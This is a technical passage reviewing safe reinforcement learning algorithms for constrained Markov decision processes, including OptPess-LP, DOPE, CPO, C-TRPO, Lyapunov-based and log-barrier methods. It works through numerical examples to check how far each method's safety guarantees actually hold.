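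The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode, and estimates the environment from these counts. It then adds an uncertainty penalty to every estimated cost and a bonus to every estimated reward. Both shrink as 1/√n after n visits. The penalty makes the agent avoid policies that might be unsafe, and the bonus encourages it to try actions it has rarely taken.

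At first the penalties are so large that even the baseline looks unsafe, but the agent runs it anyway because the designer has guaranteed that it is safe. As the counts grow, the baseline's pessimistic cost falls. Once it is below the midpoint between c₀ and d, policies close to the baseline also pass the pessimistic test, and the agent starts using a linear program to pick the policy with the highest optimistic reward that passes. For a baseline at 15 and a budget of 25, the agent switches when the baseline's pessimistic cost drops below 20.

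OptPess-LP provides episode-wise safety, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs is feasible. The total reward lost over K episodes grows at most as √K, the same rate as for earlier algorithms that violated the constraint during training. But the bound on this loss is also proportional to 1/(d − c₀), so halving the gap between d and c₀ doubles the bound.

The constants make the theorem hard to use even for tiny problems. With 10 states, four actions, 10 steps per episode, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 533/√n per step, while costs lie between 0 and 1. Even a million visits would leave a penalty of 0.53 per step, or 5.3 per episode. To pass the test, the baseline would have to cost about 10.7 less than the budget, but no 10-step episode can cost more than 10. The agent would therefore run the safe baseline for all million episodes and never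 improve.

Liu and colleagues also studied what happens if the agent knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. With only this knowledge, their second algorithm no longer keeps every policy feasible and violates the constraint in early episodes, though the signed violation stays below a constant however long training lasts.

Archana Bura and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed with *DOPE* (2021), short for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration. It also runs the baseline for a set number of episodes, then searches over policies and plausible environments together for the pair with the highest estimated reward, while still adding a safety margin to the costs. Being optimistic about the environment as well as the reward makes the agent explore more efficiently, and the margin keeps it safe.

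### The price of strict feasibility

Better algorithms can reduce the amount of data needed only so far. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best reward. They compared relaxed feasibility, where the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, with strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the limit at all. With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are:

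relaxed: S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: S A / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²).

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. The relaxed problem is as easy as unconstrained reinforcement learning. For the strict problem, Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than the second formula in the worst case.

The ratio between the two is 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². Since ζ can be at most 1/(1 − γ), this is the inverse square of the margin as a fraction of its largest possible value. Strict feasibility takes about four times as many samples if the safest policy has half the largest possible margin, and 100 times as many if it has a tenth.

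When the margin is small, errors in estimating cost can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the best policy costs 25, the budget is 25, and the learner overestimates the policy's cost by 1. To be sure of meeting the constraint, it has to use the safest policy in some episodes. If the safest policy costs 15, one episode in 11 is enough. If it costs 23, the learner has to use it in one episode in three and may lose much more reward. A smaller margin therefore requires more precise cost estimates, and halving the error takes about four times as much data.

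These results concern only the final policy and assume a simulator. An agent that learns safely in the real environment has a harder task, so it needs at least as many samples to return a strictly feasible, near-optimal policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* extends the lower bound to agents without a simulator and gives an algorithm that matches it, but the algorithm does not keep every policy feasible during learning.

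The designer may not know ζ. According to *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), ζ is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, though this requires more samples. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of two, but their method again uses the simulator.

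*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) lists the sample requirements of several algorithms that stay safe while learning. The table compares these with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues. It leaves out the factor 1/ε² and the squared margin, and assumes that the baseline is the safest policy. The last column ignores constants and logarithms, so it shows only the rough scale.

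| | Samples grow with | Multiple of the lower bound for 100 states and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, strict feasibility | S A / (1 − γ)⁵ | 1 |
| DOPE+, a 2025 successor to DOPE | S² A / (1 − γ)⁶ | 10,000 |
| DOPE | S² A / (1 − γ)⁷ | 1 million |
| OptPess-LP | S³ A / (1 − γ)⁷ | 100 million |

It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap is inherent to safe exploration and how much could be removed by better algorithms or proofs. Every bound in the table grows with the number of states. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so none of these bounds applies to it directly.

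### Learning from related tasks

Ni and Kamgarpour avoid the dependence on the number of states by using a different kind of prior knowledge. Their agent first trains in a simulator on many related tasks, where violations do no harm, and then has to safely learn a new task from the same distribution. For a robot hand, the tasks might differ in the friction of the surfaces it touches.

During training, the algorithm picks a set of representative tasks such that almost any new task is close to one of them. It learns a good policy for each, and a single cautious policy that is safe in all of them with some margin. The method assumes that such a cautious policy exists. For self-driving cars, this would mean that one policy can avoid every collision in every task.

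In the real task, the agent starts with the cautious policy. It picks the trained policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate and mixes it in with a small probability. The first probability comes from much the same calculation as the 1 per cent above, using the cautious policy's margin and the worst possible cost. The agent then compares its actual rewards and costs with the predictions. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the candidate and tries the next. If they agree, it raises the probability step by step until it uses the candidate almost all the time.

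Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent runs on the new task is feasible. The number of samples it needs from that task depends on the number of representative tasks rather than on S and A. The number of representative tasks can be small if the tasks differ in one or two ways. If they vary evenly in many dimensions, it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Ni and Kamgarpour concede that training then offers little benefit. They also prove a lower bound that matches their result up to logarithmic factors, so for some distributions of tasks no algorithm can do much better.

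In exchange, the algorithm needs a lot of simulation. The guarantee fails with probability up to 26δ plus another term, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires δ below 0.002. The algorithm begins by sampling (ln δ)²/δ² tasks, which is more than 10 million for a 95 per cent guarantee.

In the much smaller experiment, an agent had to cross a 7 by 7 grid, and the tasks differed only in how often its moves went wrong at random. The best route was a shortcut between unsafe cells when errors were rare and a detour along the edge when they were common. A policy that is safe at the highest error rate is also safe at every lower one, so the cautious policy was easy to find. On 10 new tasks, the method lost about half as much reward as the best of three alternatives, which included DOPE+, and all four methods stayed within the limit. All four started from the same cautious policy, so the difference came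 from the trained candidates. The theorem covers only new tasks from the training distribution, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from other distributions to future work.

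## Can small policy updates keep every policy within budget?

Most algorithms that keep every policy feasible from the first episode count visits to a finite number of states, which is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains ordinary neural networks without such counts. CPO starts from a feasible policy and changes it slightly at each update. If the new policy acts almost like the old one, its cost should be almost the same, and data from the old policy should be enough to predict it. Whether every policy stays within budget depends on how wrong this prediction can be.

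### Predicting the cost of a policy that has not acted

Let π be the policy that has just collected data and π′ a candidate to replace it. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) works like the ordinary advantage, but compares expected costs under π instead of rewards. An identity from Kakade and Langford's work of 2002 gives the exact difference in cost between the two policies:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_c(s, a) over the states and actions of π′.

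The average discounts later states in the usual way. Dividing by 1 − γ turns a cost per step into a total, which multiplies it by 100 when γ = 0.99.

CPO cannot use the identity directly, because the states π′ will visit are unknown until it has acted. It instead computes an estimate, called the surrogate, from the states that π visited. The surrogate can correct for the different actions, since both networks give the probability of every action. For example, if π′ is twice as likely as π to pick an action, that action counts double.

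The surrogate does not account for changes that reinforce each other. Suppose the wheeled robot enters a corridor in 10 per cent of episodes and, once inside, takes a short cut through hazards one time in ten, at a cost of 100. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. A new policy that doubles both probabilities has a true cost of 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, but the surrogate predicts only 3. It adds 1 for the extra visits to the corridor, at the old policy's cost of 10 per visit. The riskier driving raises the cost of each visit by 10, but the surrogate adds only 1 for this because it uses the old rate of entering the corridor, 10 per cent of episodes. With a budget of 3, the new policy would pass the test but exceed the budget by 1.

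The error shrinks quickly as the step gets smaller. With a step a tenth as large, which raises both probabilities only to 11 per cent, the surrogate predicts a cost of 1.20 and the true cost is 1.21, so the error is a hundredth as large.

### The divergence penalty

To turn this into a guarantee, Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error in terms of how much the policy has changed:

J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π) + surrogate change + 2γε/(1 − γ)² × D.

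D is the total variation between the two policies, averaged over the states that π visits. If a robot turned left half the time in some state and now does so 60 per cent of the time, the total variation there is 0.1. The number ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state. In the corridor example ε is 10, because the new driving style adds 10 to the cost of a visit.

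The bound has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because it covers the total cost rather than the cost per step. It has a second because one different action can put the robot in different states for the rest of the episode. Earlier bounds used the largest policy change in any state, but the new proof uses only the average change, which an algorithm can estimate from its data.

Trust-region methods measure change by the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By a standard inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so the last term becomes a penalty on the square root of the KL divergence. The first version of CPO adds this penalty to the predicted cost and requires the sum to stay within d. It also subtracts a similar penalty from the predicted reward. If the first policy is feasible and all the quantities are exact, every later policy is feasible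 too and the reward never falls. The update always has a solution, because keeping the current policy makes the divergence zero.

Unfortunately, the updates guaranteed to stay within budget barely change the policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty added to the predicted cost is about 14,000 times the square root of the KL divergence. If the current policy has a cost of 15, the budget is 25 and the surrogate predicts no change in cost, the penalty can be at most 10. This limits the KL divergence to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A robot that turned left 50 per cent of the time could increase that to only about 50.05 per cent in one update.

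The problem gets worse if the designer doesn't know ε and uses its largest possible value. At γ = 0.99, the penalty on the reward is then at least 99 times any possible gain in the surrogate, so the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged. Achiam and colleagues say only that the steps would be too small in practice.

### The trust region and its bound

CPO therefore drops both penalties and puts a fixed limit on the KL divergence:

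maximise the surrogate reward, subject to J_c(π) + surrogate change in cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

Here δ is the size of the trust region and is unrelated to the δ in the confidence level 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the value in the original experiments, a robot's probability of turning left could rise from 50 per cent to 57 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. But the limit applies to the average change over visited states, so behaviour in a rare state can change far more. If a state accounts for 1 per cent of visits and nothing else changes, the probability of an action there could rise from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent.

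Since the surrogate cost is now within budget by construction, only the divergence term can push the true cost over it. This gives CPO's worst-case bound:

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, even for a robot that never leaves a hazard zone, so the theorem is true but rules out nothing here.

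Shrinking the trust region reduces the permitted excess slowly, because the bound depends on the square root of δ. Bringing the excess down to 1 would require a δ about two million times smaller. A smaller ε would help more, and ε usually falls when the policy changes less. But the algorithm cannot measure ε, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited. The original experiments used γ = 0.995, for which the same calculation gives an excess of about 5,600, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

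Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight only in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical. The real excess may be far below the bound, but experiments would have to show that.

### What the practical algorithm changes

Even the trust-region problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO approximates it. It replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations around the current parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The trust region becomes an ellipsoid in parameter space, and a flat boundary separates the parameters with acceptable predicted cost from the rest. There are three cases:

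- If the whole ellipsoid is on the safe side, CPO ignores the constraint and takes an ordinary step towards higher reward.
- If the boundary cuts through the ellipsoid, CPO moves in the reward direction minus ν times the cost direction, where ν is just large enough to stay on the safe side.
- If the whole ellipsoid is on the unsafe side, no permitted step satisfies the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.

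The weight ν plays the same role as in the primal-dual method, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update, so it can go from zero to a large value in a single step.

Because the approximations may be inaccurate, CPO checks each proposed step with a line search. It recalculates the surrogate cost and the divergence for the new parameters, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. The line search catches errors from the straight-line approximation, but it still uses the old policy's data, so it cannot catch the kind of error in the corridor example.

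The theorem does not account for sampling error. Suppose the wheeled robot's true average cost is 30, with a standard deviation of 30 between episodes. The average over a batch of 30 episodes then has a standard error of about 5.5, and in about 18 per cent of batches the robot would appear to be within its budget of 25. Rare dangers are even harder to detect from samples. If the old policy enters the tunnel from the previous section once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 30 almost certainly contains no visit, so the data contain no evidence of a pit, whereas the exact cost advantages in the theorem would include it.

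Achiam and colleagues compensate for these errors with a safety margin, using a method they call cost shaping. The shaped cost of each step is the real cost, which is 1 in an unsafe state, plus the estimated probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state soon. A small neural network predicts this probability and keeps learning throughout training. A robot with an estimated 80 per cent chance of entering a hazard therefore incurs a cost of 0.8 while it is still outside. The added term is never negative, so a policy that satisfies the constraint on the shaped cost also satisfies the real one, even if the predictor is poor. A poor predictor may, however, leave too little margin where the robot needs it.

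CPO thus exists in three versions with different guarantees.

| Version | Guarantee for each new policy |
|---|---|
| Penalised update with exact quantities | Expected cost of at most d, if the first policy is feasible |
| Trust-region update with exact quantities | Expected cost of at most d plus the worst-case excess, whenever the update has a solution |
| Implemented algorithm with approximations and samples | None proved |

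In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which is accurate for the trust-region update only if "near" allows an excess of 1,400. They go further in the body of the paper, saying that no existing method for continuous problems guarantees that every policy during learning will satisfy the constraints, and presenting CPO as the first to do so. They later write that CPO "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training" and works for neural networks, but this is true only of the penalised update, which they did not use. In their closing discussion, they more carefully say that CPO approximates the guaranteed algorithm and approximately satisfies the constraints.

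### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, Gather and the Circle task from the first section. In Gather, a robot receives a reward of 10 for each green apple and a cost of 1 for each red bomb. A point-shaped robot and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a humanoid did only Circle. The results are averages over five training runs for the point robot and ten for the others.

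CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on all five combinations and roughly held it there. With the point robot, it matched the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or undershot on the way, as in the Ant-Circle spike described earlier. An unconstrained algorithm exceeded the limit on all five, so the constraints did matter.

The researchers plotted the shaped cost, which is what the algorithm limits, except in Point-Gather, where they used no cost shaping. This makes the results look less safe than they were, because the real cost is never higher than the shaped cost. In a separate comparison on the real cost, CPO without shaping came close to satisfying the constraint, and shaping made up for almost all of the remaining error.

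These are good results for a method with no useful bound, but they don't show that every policy was feasible. If the average over ten runs is at the limit, some of the runs are probably above it. The researchers also chose the settings by trial and error. For the ant and the humanoid, one setting of the cost advantage estimator made the algorithm overestimate how fast the cost changes and take unsafe steps, so they searched for a better value. A robot that has to be safe from its first episode can't try out settings this way.

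### Reshaping the trust region

The constraint has no effect on CPO's updates as long as the whole trust region looks safe, and the policy then goes straight up to the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives this and noisy estimates of the cost advantage as the two reasons why CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit in practice.

Their algorithm, C-TRPO, changes the shape of the trust region instead. It adds to the KL divergence a second term that grows as the new policy's cost approaches the budget. One version of this term is −u − ln(1 − u), where u is the share of the remaining budget that the update would use. The term is about 0.005 for a tenth of the remaining budget, 0.19 for half and 1.4 for nine tenths, and it is infinite for all of it. With a trust region of 0.01 and equal weight on the two terms, an update can use at most about 13.5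 per cent of the remaining budget. If the budget is 25 and the policy's cost is 15, one update could raise the cost to 16.35 at most. The next update would then have less room, so the cost can approach the budget but never reach it.

C-TRPO would keep every policy feasible after a feasible start if it could calculate u exactly. But u depends on the cost of a policy that has not been run yet, so C-TRPO has to use the same surrogate as CPO. Its worst-case bound also has the same form, except that δ shrinks by the amount the new term uses up. Even if that were 99 per cent of the trust region, the excess of 1,400 would fall only to 140, which is still more than the highest possible cost.

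Milosevic and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and exact gradients. Under these conditions, a policy that starts in the safe set never leaves it and converges to the best feasible policy. However, the proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that the parameters can represent every possible policy, as in a table with an entry for each state and action. The neural networks in the experiments do not meet these assumptions, and they are not trained with infinitely small steps. They nevertheless say in the abstract that C-TRPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training.

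The practical version has a recovery step like CPO's, except that after a violation it must reduce the cost to below 80 per cent of the budget before it pursues reward again. With a budget of 25, the robot's cost has to fall below 20. Without this gap, a policy that starts out infeasible can get stuck at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps for each. They measured the strong violation over all of training. C-TRPO's total was clearly lower than those of the other high-reward algorithms, and unlike CPO, it ended training within the limit in the combined results. P3O, a more cautious method, violated the limits even less but earned less reward. C-TRPO's total was still above zero. Milosevic and colleagues leave the analysis of learning from limited data to future work.

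*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes C3PO, a simpler version that the same team built later. Each update may use a fixed share of the remaining budget, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for anything beyond that. With their setting of 5 per cent, a policy needs at least 45 updates to use up nine tenths of its initial margin. If the policy is already over budget, the penalty applies until the predicted cost is back at the limit. The paper's only theorems show that if the penalty is large enough, the penalised update has the same solutions as the constrained one.

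Milosevic and colleagues distinguish between safe exploration and safe convergence, and C3PO deliberately allows unsafe policies during training. They credit it with "strict feasibility during training" in the introduction, but report in the results section that it was feasible in most iterations, and list theoretical guarantees as future work in the conclusion. With a limit of 25, C3PO and C-TRPO each finished within budget on six of eight tasks. On the two tasks where C3PO exceeded the limit, its average final costs were 53.4 and 37.9, compared with 34.0 and 23.3 for C-TRPO. C-TRPO also exceeded the limit on a different task, by 0.3.

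### Starting from an infeasible policy

CPO and C-TRPO assume that the first policy is within budget. This is often true of an untrained robot that barely moves, but an untrained drone may fall and exceed the budget. If a policy has a constraint cost of 60 and the budget is 25, there may be no policy within budget that a single step can reach. CPO can then only take recovery steps, which its bound does not cover.

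Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by letting updates exceed the budget with a penalty. Their algorithm, FCPO, subtracts σ for each unit of predicted excess, so every update has a solution, whatever the starting policy. When a strict constraint can be met, a large enough σ gives the same best solution as the strict constraint.

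Sun and colleagues' main theorem covers an idealised update that includes the full divergence penalties from CPO's first version. If the current policy is feasible, the next one is too, and its reward is at least as high. If the current policy is infeasible, the violation does not increase, but it may stay the same, so this theorem alone does not ensure that the policy ever becomes feasible. Like Achiam and colleagues, they found that such updates may be tiny and switched to a trust region. The bound for this second version is CPO's bound plus any excess that the surrogate still predicts, so from an infeasible start it is even weaker than CPO's. The implemented algorithm replaces the trust region with the clipping rule from PPO and splits each update into three simpler problems.

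FCPO met the cost limit of 25 on six of eight tasks and had the highest average reward on all eight. On the other two, in which a robot drives to a goal past obstacles, its average costs were about 30 and 31. Sun and colleagues tried four values of σ between 5 and 40, but the cost on both tasks exceeded the limit with all four. Raising the penalty cannot help if the surrogate fails to predict that the cost will exceed the limit.

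The main results are weak evidence about safety during training, because they come from the finished policies with random exploration switched off. On one of the circle tasks, the finished policy earned a reward of 96, about twice as much as during training, so it behaved quite differently from the policies used in training. On the other circle task, CPO and P3O have the same reward, cost and standard deviations to two decimal places. Two different algorithms are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so at least one of the entries is probably a copying error.

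Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also aim to make a policy safer step by step instead of forcing it into the feasible set at once. Their method first computes an improved policy, which a neural network need not be able to represent, and then trains a network to imitate it. They prove that the first stage contracts towards the feasible set and that methods of this kind converge to it. They report that this makes learning more stable early in training, before the policy has learned where the limits are, and that even their simplest algorithm matches or beats highly tuned alternatives.

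If each update removed a fifth of the excess, a policy that starts 40 over budget would still be about 4 over after ten updates, and every policy up to that point would have violated the constraint. The network must also imitate the improved policy accurately. If the imitation error adds more cost than the first stage removed, the new policy will be less safe than the old one.

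## Can Lyapunov functions and logarithmic barriers do better?

CPO accepted an unsafe policy in the corridor example because its surrogate used the old policy's rate of entering the corridor. Two other methods also start from a feasible policy and try to keep every later one feasible, but they control the error differently. The Lyapunov method gives each state an allowance for future costs, so that it accounts for the combined effect of riskier behaviour in different states. The logarithmic barrier method adds a penalty to the objective that grows as the policy's cost approaches the budget.

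### An allowance for every state

In control theory, a Lyapunov function tracks the energy that a system loses over time. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used one to track expected cost instead. L(s) is the most that the agent may still spend, on average, between state s and the end of the episode. Given a safe baseline policy, L must meet three conditions:

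- In the starting state, L is at most the budget d.
- L is never negative, and it is 0 once the episode has ended.
- In every other state, if the agent follows the baseline, the expected cost of the next step plus the expected value of L after it is at most L(s).

Any other policy that meets the last condition in every state is also feasible. Under such a policy, L falls on average by at least the cost of each step, so the expected cost of an episode cannot exceed the starting value of L, which is at most d.

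This replaces the single constraint on the whole episode with one constraint per state:

Σₐ π(a | s) · Q_L(s, a) ≤ L(s).

Here Q_L(s, a) is the cost of action a plus the average of L in the next state. Once L is fixed, the Q_L values are constants, so the constraint is linear in the action probabilities. A small linear program can then find the best permitted probabilities in each state.

The simplest choice for L is the baseline's own expected remaining cost, but this makes no use of the budget the baseline leaves over. Chow and colleagues therefore add a surcharge to the cost of each step and set L to the baseline's expected remaining cost with surcharges included. They make the surcharges as large as possible while keeping L at the start within d. If the surcharge is the same in every state, it equals the unused budget divided by the average episode length. For the wheeled robot, with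 a baseline cost of 15, a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the surcharge is 0.01 per step.

The corridor example has two states: the junction, where the robot decides whether to enter, and the corridor. The baseline enters in 10 per cent of episodes and, once inside, takes the short cut 10 per cent of the time, at a cost of 100. Its expected cost is 1, and the budget is 3. An episode has 1.1 decisions on average, so the uniform surcharge is 2/1.1, or about 1.82. L is therefore 10 + 1.82 = 11.82 in the corridor and 1.82 + 0.1 × 11.82 = 3 at the junction. The robot may take the short cut with a probability of at most 11.82/100 and enter the corridor with a probability of at most 3/11.82.

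| | No surcharge | Uniform surcharge | Surcharge only in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at the junction | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| L in the corridor | 10 | 11.8 | 30 |
| Highest probability of entering | 10% | 25.4% | 10% |
| Highest probability of the short cut | 10% | 11.8% | 30% |
| Highest expected cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The policy that passed CPO's test despite a cost of 4 had raised both probabilities to 20 per cent, and all three versions of L rule it out. The constraint at the junction uses the corridor's full allowance instead of the old policy's cost in the corridor, so it remains valid if the robot drives more riskily there, up to that allowance. The last column shows the solution that Chow and colleagues' linear program would give, because the program maximises the sum of the surcharges and therefore puts everything into the least visited state.

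### What the exact method guarantees

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and the number of states is finite, it can do these calculations exactly. It computes L for the current policy, finds the best permitted policy, and uses that as the next baseline. Chow and colleagues call this safe policy iteration and prove that if the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the reward never falls. Unlike CPO's trust-region bound, this theorem allows no excess over the budget.

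However, it does not ensure a good final policy. Suppose the robot earns 10 for entering the corridor and 1 more for taking the short cut. The best feasible policy always enters and takes the short cut 3 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 10.03. With the uniform surcharge, the first update raises both probabilities to their limits, 25.4 and 11.8 per cent, because both bring in reward. The robot has now used its whole budget, so the next surcharge is zero and neither probability can rise. To enter more often, the robot would first have to take the short cut less often, but each state is updated separately and that change alone would lower the reward, so the average reward stays at about 2.6.

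Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted policies include the best one if the baseline is already very close to it. For the wheeled robot, the total variation distance between the baseline's action probabilities and the best policy's could be at most 5 in a million in any state. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check and that safe policy iteration is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

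Safe policy iteration did better than this in tests where an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles and 5 per cent of its moves went in a random direction. It found feasible policies with good rewards at every obstacle density up to 50 per cent. The primal-dual method earned near-optimal rewards in most settings but began to violate the constraint as the obstacles became denser. Two older methods with stricter substitute constraints stayed feasible but hardly improved on the baseline.

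### What neural networks take away

For larger problems, Chow and colleagues train one network to predict the remaining cost and another to predict the remaining number of steps. They use these predictions to calculate the surcharge and L, solve the linear program for a batch of states, and train a policy network to imitate the solutions. Their claim of safety during training assumes that the value and policy networks have low errors.

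Small errors matter because they add up over the episode. The wheeled robot's surcharge is only 0.01 per step. If the cost network underestimates the cost of the new policy's choices by 0.02 in every state, the bound on the policy's expected cost rises by 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, from 25 to 45. In the corridor example, if the network predicts a cost of 50 for the short cut instead of 100, the robot's expected cost can reach 6 on a budget of 3. The policy network can also imitate the solutions badly, or choose entirely different actions in states outside the batch.

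Chow and colleagues tested two neural versions on the grid, with budgets of 1 and 5 obstacle hits per episode. The agent saw either its position or an image of the whole map. Once the algorithms had found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe, whereas the primal-dual versions were more prone to violations. But the researchers started the agents from random policies to make the task harder, so the theorem's main condition did not hold at the start. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can keep a safe policy safe, but it does not show that training was safe from the first episode.

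*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the method to continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor. The sum over actions in each state's constraint becomes an integral, which often has no closed form, and a continuous state space has infinitely many such constraints. One of the paper's two solutions calculates a correction to the policy in closed form and builds it into the network as a "safety layer". According to the paper, its algorithms return safe policies both during training and at convergence. With a closed-form correction, the agent doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, but the quality of the correction is limited by the quality of the estimate of L.

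### A penalty that grows near the limit

The interior-point approach does not give each state its own constraint. It puts the budget into the objective:

maximise J_r(π) + η · log(d − J_c(π)).

The difference d − J_c is the gap between the policy's cost and the budget. As the gap closes, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so a policy that maximises this objective always keeps some distance from the limit, and η sets that distance. This barrier depends on the expected cost of a whole policy, unlike the barrier functions that engineers define on the states of a system.

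For example, suppose the task is to maximize a single number θ subject to θ ≤ 1, with η = 0.1. The barrier objective is θ + 0.1 · log(1 − θ). Its gradient, 1 − 0.1/(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.9, so that is the optimum. A smaller η would move the optimum closer to 1.

The barrier alone doesn't keep θ below 1 on the way there. At θ = 0.5 the gradient is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so an update with step size 1 moves θ to 1.3, which is outside the feasible set. The algorithm never evaluated the gradient close to θ = 1, where the barrier is steep.

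To stay inside, the algorithm must move by less than the gap, which is 0.5 at θ = 0.5 but only 0.05 at θ = 0.95. If the gradient were exact, any fixed step size below 0.4 would be safe here, because the gradient weakens near the optimum and reverses beyond it. But an agent must estimate the gap from noisy data. Suppose θ is 0.95 and the agent measures a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.05. The true gradient is −1, but the estimate is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = +0.5, so a step size of 0.3 moves θ by 0.15, to 1.1, which is past the limit of 1. To be safe with noisy data, the step has to shrink with the smallest gap consistent with the measurements.

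Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm called LB-SGD on this principle. It allows each step to use up at most half of the remaining gap. From θ = 0.5, the next value can be at most 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. In general, the distance moved must be at most

gap / (2 × slope + √(gap × M)),

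where the slope is how fast the cost changes in the direction of the step, and M limits how fast the slope itself can change. LB-SGD uses a pessimistic estimate of the gap and of the slope, but the designer has to supply M. A further limit on the step size stops the algorithm from overshooting where the barrier is steep.

The safety proof is an induction like the one for safe sets of states. If the current parameters are feasible and the estimates are within their error bounds, the next parameters are also feasible. If the error bounds fail with probability δ for each constraint at each step, then with m constraints and T steps, all the parameters the algorithm tries are feasible with probability at least 1 − mTδ. As *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) notes, the guarantee depends not only on the barrier but also on the safe start, the quality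 of the measurements, and the rules for step size and sampling.

### From general functions to policies

LB-SGD works for any smooth objective and constraint, but in general it only finds a point that small changes cannot improve much. Ni and Kamgarpour adapted it to constrained Markov decision processes and proved a stronger result. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, uses them to estimate J_r, J_c and their gradients, and takes a step of the permitted size. The method needs neither a simulator nor a model of the environment.

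Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − mTδ, every policy is feasible, which is episode-wise safety for a discounted expected cost. With the same probability, the final policy's reward is close to the best possible, and reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier policy-gradient method under the same conditions, C-NPG-PDA, takes about 1/ε⁴ samples, but it uses a simulator and guarantees zero violation only on average. Ignoring constants, the extra factor of 1/ε² is 100 when ε = 0.1.

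The theorem makes five main assumptions. Safety depends on only three of them.

| Assumption | In plain words | Needed for | Does a deep network meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible start | The designer knows a policy that meets the budget with some margin | Safety | It depends on the task |
| Smoothness | The log-probabilities of actions change gradually with the parameters, at a known maximum rate | Safety | It can, with smooth units and bounded weights, but someone has to find the rate |
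| A way back | Near the limit, some change to the parameters always lowers the cost at a minimum rate | Safety | It may, but checking every policy near the limit is impractical |
| Fisher non-degeneracy | Every change to the parameters noticeably changes how the agent acts | Good final reward | Often not |
| Bounded transfer error | The network can represent the improvements that the data call for, including in states that the best policy would visit | Good final reward | Larger networks come closer |

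Fisher non-degeneracy matters because the algorithm stops when the gradient is small. If some parameters have almost no effect on behaviour, the gradient can be small even though the policy is poor. Ni and Kamgarpour show that networks with a softmax output, the usual choice for discrete actions, fail this assumption as they become more certain of their actions. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, always fail it. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output the same, so some change to the parameters always has no effect on behaviour. Simple Gaussian policies for continuous actions meet the assumption, but a Gaussian policy whose mean comes from a ReLU network does not.

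If the network cannot represent the necessary improvements, the transfer error leaves a shortfall in reward that more data will not remove. Neither of these failures makes the agent unsafe, because a robot stuck with a feasible but mediocre policy is still within its budget.

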